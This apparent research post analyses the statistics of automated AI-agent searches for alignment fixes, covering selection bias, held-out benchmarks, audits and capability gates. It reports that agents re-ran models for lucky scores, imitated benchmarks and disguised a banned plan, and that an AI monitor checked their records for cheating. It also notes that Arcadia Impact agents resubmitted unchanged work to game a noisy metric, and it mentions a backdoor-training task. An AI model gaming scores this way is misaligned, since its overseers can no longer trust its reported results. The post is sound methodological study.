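*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) removed some of these opportunities. Agents submitted a trained model instead of predictions, and a separate program scored it on items they never saw. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, with about 30 minutes of training per method. Across all ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods, ranging from 44 for reward hacking to 216 for sycophancy.

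Each failure had three to five benchmarks for the agents to optimise, averaging about 200 items each. On each benchmark, the study measures what fraction of the gap a method closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.80 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, and it is zero if the score on any benchmark does not improve.

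The geometric mean rewards broad improvement, but it is very sensitive to noise on the weakest benchmark. The winning sycophancy method closed 68% of the distance on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies about 8% on the third. If that benchmark has 200 items and the untrained model scores 0.5 on it, a change of one standard error in the third result would move the overall score to about 14% or 32%.

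The effect is smaller when a method does equally well on every benchmark. A method that closes half the distance on each of three such benchmarks scores 50% overall, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best of 150 methods of that quality would appear to score 59%.

Chen and colleagues state that their headline number, the best score among roughly 150 methods, is biased upwards. This bias matters most in the comparison with human researchers, who submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures and could not revise them. The best agent-designed method beat the best human idea on all seven. For jailbreaks, the scores were 67% and 10%, a gap far too large for selection bias to explain. For sycophancy, they were 26% and 12%, and noise could account for much of that difference.

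A chart of the best score so far can't show how much the agents improved, because the best score never falls. Even if all methods were equally good, the expected best score would rise by half a standard error between the 38th method and the 150th.

### The held-out benchmark and the audit

Two further tests provide stronger evidence. Each of the ten failures had a held-out benchmark that the agents never optimised, and on all ten benchmarks the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model. If none of the ten had been a real improvement and the results were independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000.

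Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark, which they call a validation set for this purpose, to choose which of the leading methods to test further. Choosing this way makes the benchmark score for the chosen method slightly too high. If they chose among three equally good methods on 200 items, the excess would be just under 3 points.

The final test was Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. Chen and colleagues did not use Petri to select methods in the ten main searches, so it served as a confirmation sample. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

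In three later searches on larger models, the agents optimised the Petri score. The best of more than 50 attempts to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 closed 65% of the distance to a perfect audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is also biased upwards, because the best attempt was chosen by the same score.

Fresh items from the same benchmark would not catch every kind of overfitting. In one experiment, agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The winning method also closed 69% of the gap on the held-out benchmark, but of two related benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. A team that relied on the held-out benchmark alone would have concluded that the method worked broadly.

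Gains also failed to transfer in the jailbreak work. Three teams of agents each optimised for a different benchmark, training and scoring 453 methods in total. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method's average change on three refusal benchmarks the team had not seen was within 0.03 of zero. The agents had not seen any test items, so they had fitted the style of a benchmark rather than its questions.

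### The capability gate

The study rejects a method if its 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests lies entirely below the untrained model's. The tests are 300 questions from MMLU, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions. At 75% accuracy on 200 questions, each interval extends 6 points either way, so the score has to fall by 12 points before the intervals stop overlapping. Chen and colleagues calculate that this check can miss drops of up to 11 to 13 points, and say that it rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged.

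IFEval scores fell for all ten winners, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within the noise by the gate's standard, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be chance, even though some winners share a baseline. Anthropic's announcement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

All the models answer the same questions, so a paired comparison would make the gate more sensitive. If two models disagree on 15% of 200 questions, a drop of about 5 points is significant. A non-inferiority test would still need many more questions.

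A gate can also be too sensitive. In the searches on larger models, a method failed the gate if it made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often, as scored from 1 to 10 over 548 conversations. In the search on a 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method averaged 1.015, compared with 1.002 for the untrained model, and passed by 0.001. Another method scored higher on safety (42.8 against 38.7) but failed with a refusal score of 1.034. Both would have passed if the team had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of 0.1.

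### Lucky re-runs

After each search, an AI monitor read the agents' records for signs of cheating. It flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent re-ran the same model to try to get a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The other 13 mostly involved imitating the benchmarks or disguising a banned plan. One re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard, but no flagged method became a reported winner.

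Scoring the same model again on the same items changes only the randomness in its answers and in the grading. A slightly altered method can score higher by chance from that randomness and from a new training run, and nothing about it should trigger the monitor. The agents produced many such variations. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95% did. Excluding deliberate re-runs therefore removes only a small part of the upward bias.

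A leaderboard could make re-runs useful by showing the average of all of a method's scores instead of the highest. Agents would gain nothing on average from re-running a method that got a lucky score, and each re-run with a new seed would show how much the method varies between training runs.

Arcadia Impact's alignment team, which runs similar searches, has seen re-running dominate an entire search. Its runs typically use four to six Claude agents for about 16 hours and produce a couple of hundred submissions. The software scores every submission on a held-out metric but posts the result to a leaderboard that the agents can see, so the metric is part of the search.

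In one run, the agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post, which AI judges scored. After about 150 submissions the text had barely changed, because all the agents had started resubmitting the same work and waiting for a high score. The same thing happened in a second run with a different model. In another task, the agents had to teach a model artificial concepts. The score rose steadily, but one agent decided the metric was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row.

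In the run that the researchers considered most successful, the task was to train a backdoor that survives further fine-tuning. The metric reached its maximum almost at once, and when this happened the agents designed harder tests for themselves. Agents seem most tempted to resubmit when real improvements are small compared with the noise in the score. Three tasks are too few to establish this, and Arcadia Impact found much of the misbehaviour by questioning agents during the run, which can't reliably show how often it occurs.

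### The four selection errors in these searches

Neither Anthropic study estimates how often its search picked a method that was not the best. This probably happened often, since methods that share an approach tend to score close together and each was tested on only a few hundred safety items.

The resulting loss may be small. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard, with 100 audits each. Lower scores are safer:

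| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median method was about as safe as the winner on deception and almost as safe on prompt injection. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop predicting audit scores beyond some point, that the small models may have reached their limit, or that returns may diminish without stopping. Noise is another possible reason, since the winner's leaderboard lead is partly luck. Whatever the explanation, a team could accept any method within a tolerance of the best and use the samples it saves for other tests.

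The held-out benchmarks and the audits provide good evidence that the ten winners, as a group, really improved on the baseline. The evidence is weaker for claims about one particular failure. It is also weaker for claims about methods than for claims about models, because an agent's method normally got a single training run, whereas each human idea got three seeds.

The fourth error, overstating the winner's score, remains uncorrected. Petri uses a different scale from the leaderboard, so it can't show how much a winning score of 82% on deception is inflated. Scoring each winner once more on new items from the same benchmarks would have shown this.

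Results also vary between repeats of a whole search. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system, such as the forum where agents share results, and saw differences of 6 to 9 points on sycophancy. They treat these differences as only suggestive, because repeating a search under the same conditions changed the result by more than that. Their test of whether human ideas help as a starting point provides much better evidence, because they ran 30 searches with human ideas and 30 without. The two groups did about equally well.

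### No early elimination or correction

Neither study uses successive elimination, a sequential test or a correction for multiple comparisons, and Chen and colleagues' appendices do not describe any either. Every method that reaches the evaluator gets the full set of tests. Each confidence interval covers a single comparison and is not adjusted for the 150 methods or for repeated looks at the data. A search ends when its time runs out or its score levels off, and Chen and colleagues leave deciding when to stop an experiment early to future work. They keep a complete log of methods, each with a description frozen before training, and any later correction for multiple comparisons would need that log.

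Training and evaluation each have a budget of about 30 minutes, so eliminating two thirds of the methods after a fifth of their evaluation items would save about a quarter of the total computing time. The evaluator could also start with the benchmark that is hardest to improve, because a method that fails there scores zero overall.

Ending the search earlier might save more. In the search on the 72-billion-parameter model, 112 of the 227 submissions came after the eventual winner. This was clear only in hindsight, and a stopping rule would have to weigh the resources needed for another submission against the chance of finding a better method.

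Wen and colleagues object to choosing ideas by score alone. A method may score badly because its training became unstable. An agent that reads the logs can fix the method, but a rule based only on the score would abandon the whole direction. Their evidence comes from development runs that they did not validate at full scale. The objection suggests that elimination should end testing of a particular trained model but leave the agent free to revise the idea and submit it as a new candidate.

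### A calculation for 30,000 samples

The following split of the running example's 30,000 samples is a calculation that nobody has tested. It assumes that the agents produce 150 methods during the screening stage and receive no scores after that.

| Stage | Models | Items per model | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 150 | 60 | 9,000 |
| Elimination | Best 25 | 240 | 6,000 |
| Repeat training | Best 5 methods, four new runs each | 300 | 6,000 |
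| Safety confirmation | Four more runs of the winner, plus the baseline | 880 | 4,400 |
| Capability confirmation | One model from the winner, plus the baseline | 2,300 | 4,600 |

Each stage uses new items and no scores from earlier stages. Models in the same stage are tested on the same items, except that in repeat training each method's four runs use four different sets of 300 items.

Suppose one method has a true mean of 0.75, 49 have 0.70 and 100 have 0.45. Scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, as Chang and colleagues found for safety training, and any two of the stronger models disagree on 15% of prompts. This design then picks the best method about two thirds of the time. Giving every method 200 shared prompts and picking the highest score succeeds about one third of the time and uses all 30,000 samples, leaving none to confirm the choice.

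Most of the remaining failures happen in the first two stages, where each method has only one trained model, which may have come from an unlucky run. Repeat training almost always identifies the best of the five finalists, but it requires 20 more training runs. Confirmation takes another four, which brings the total to 174.

If the variation between runs is as assumed, the safety confirmation estimates the winner's improvement over the baseline to within about 3.3 points and has about an 85% chance of detecting a true improvement of 5 points. The capability confirmation is the earlier non-inferiority test with 2,300 questions, and its result applies only to the model tested.

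The design gives agents scores from only 60 prompts during the search, with a standard error of about 6 points, so they would have trouble seeing whether a small change helped. It also requires 2,380 different safety prompts, far more than the 200 or so in a typical benchmark from Chen and colleagues' study.

The number of scored responses is less of an obstacle. Scoring 150 methods in that study takes roughly 195,000 to 255,000 responses for each failure, with three to five safety benchmarks of 200 items each and 700 capability questions per method. The capability questions account for 105,000 of these responses. Using those 105,000 on only 15 finalists would give each finalist 7,000 questions, about three times as many as the capability confirmation in the table.
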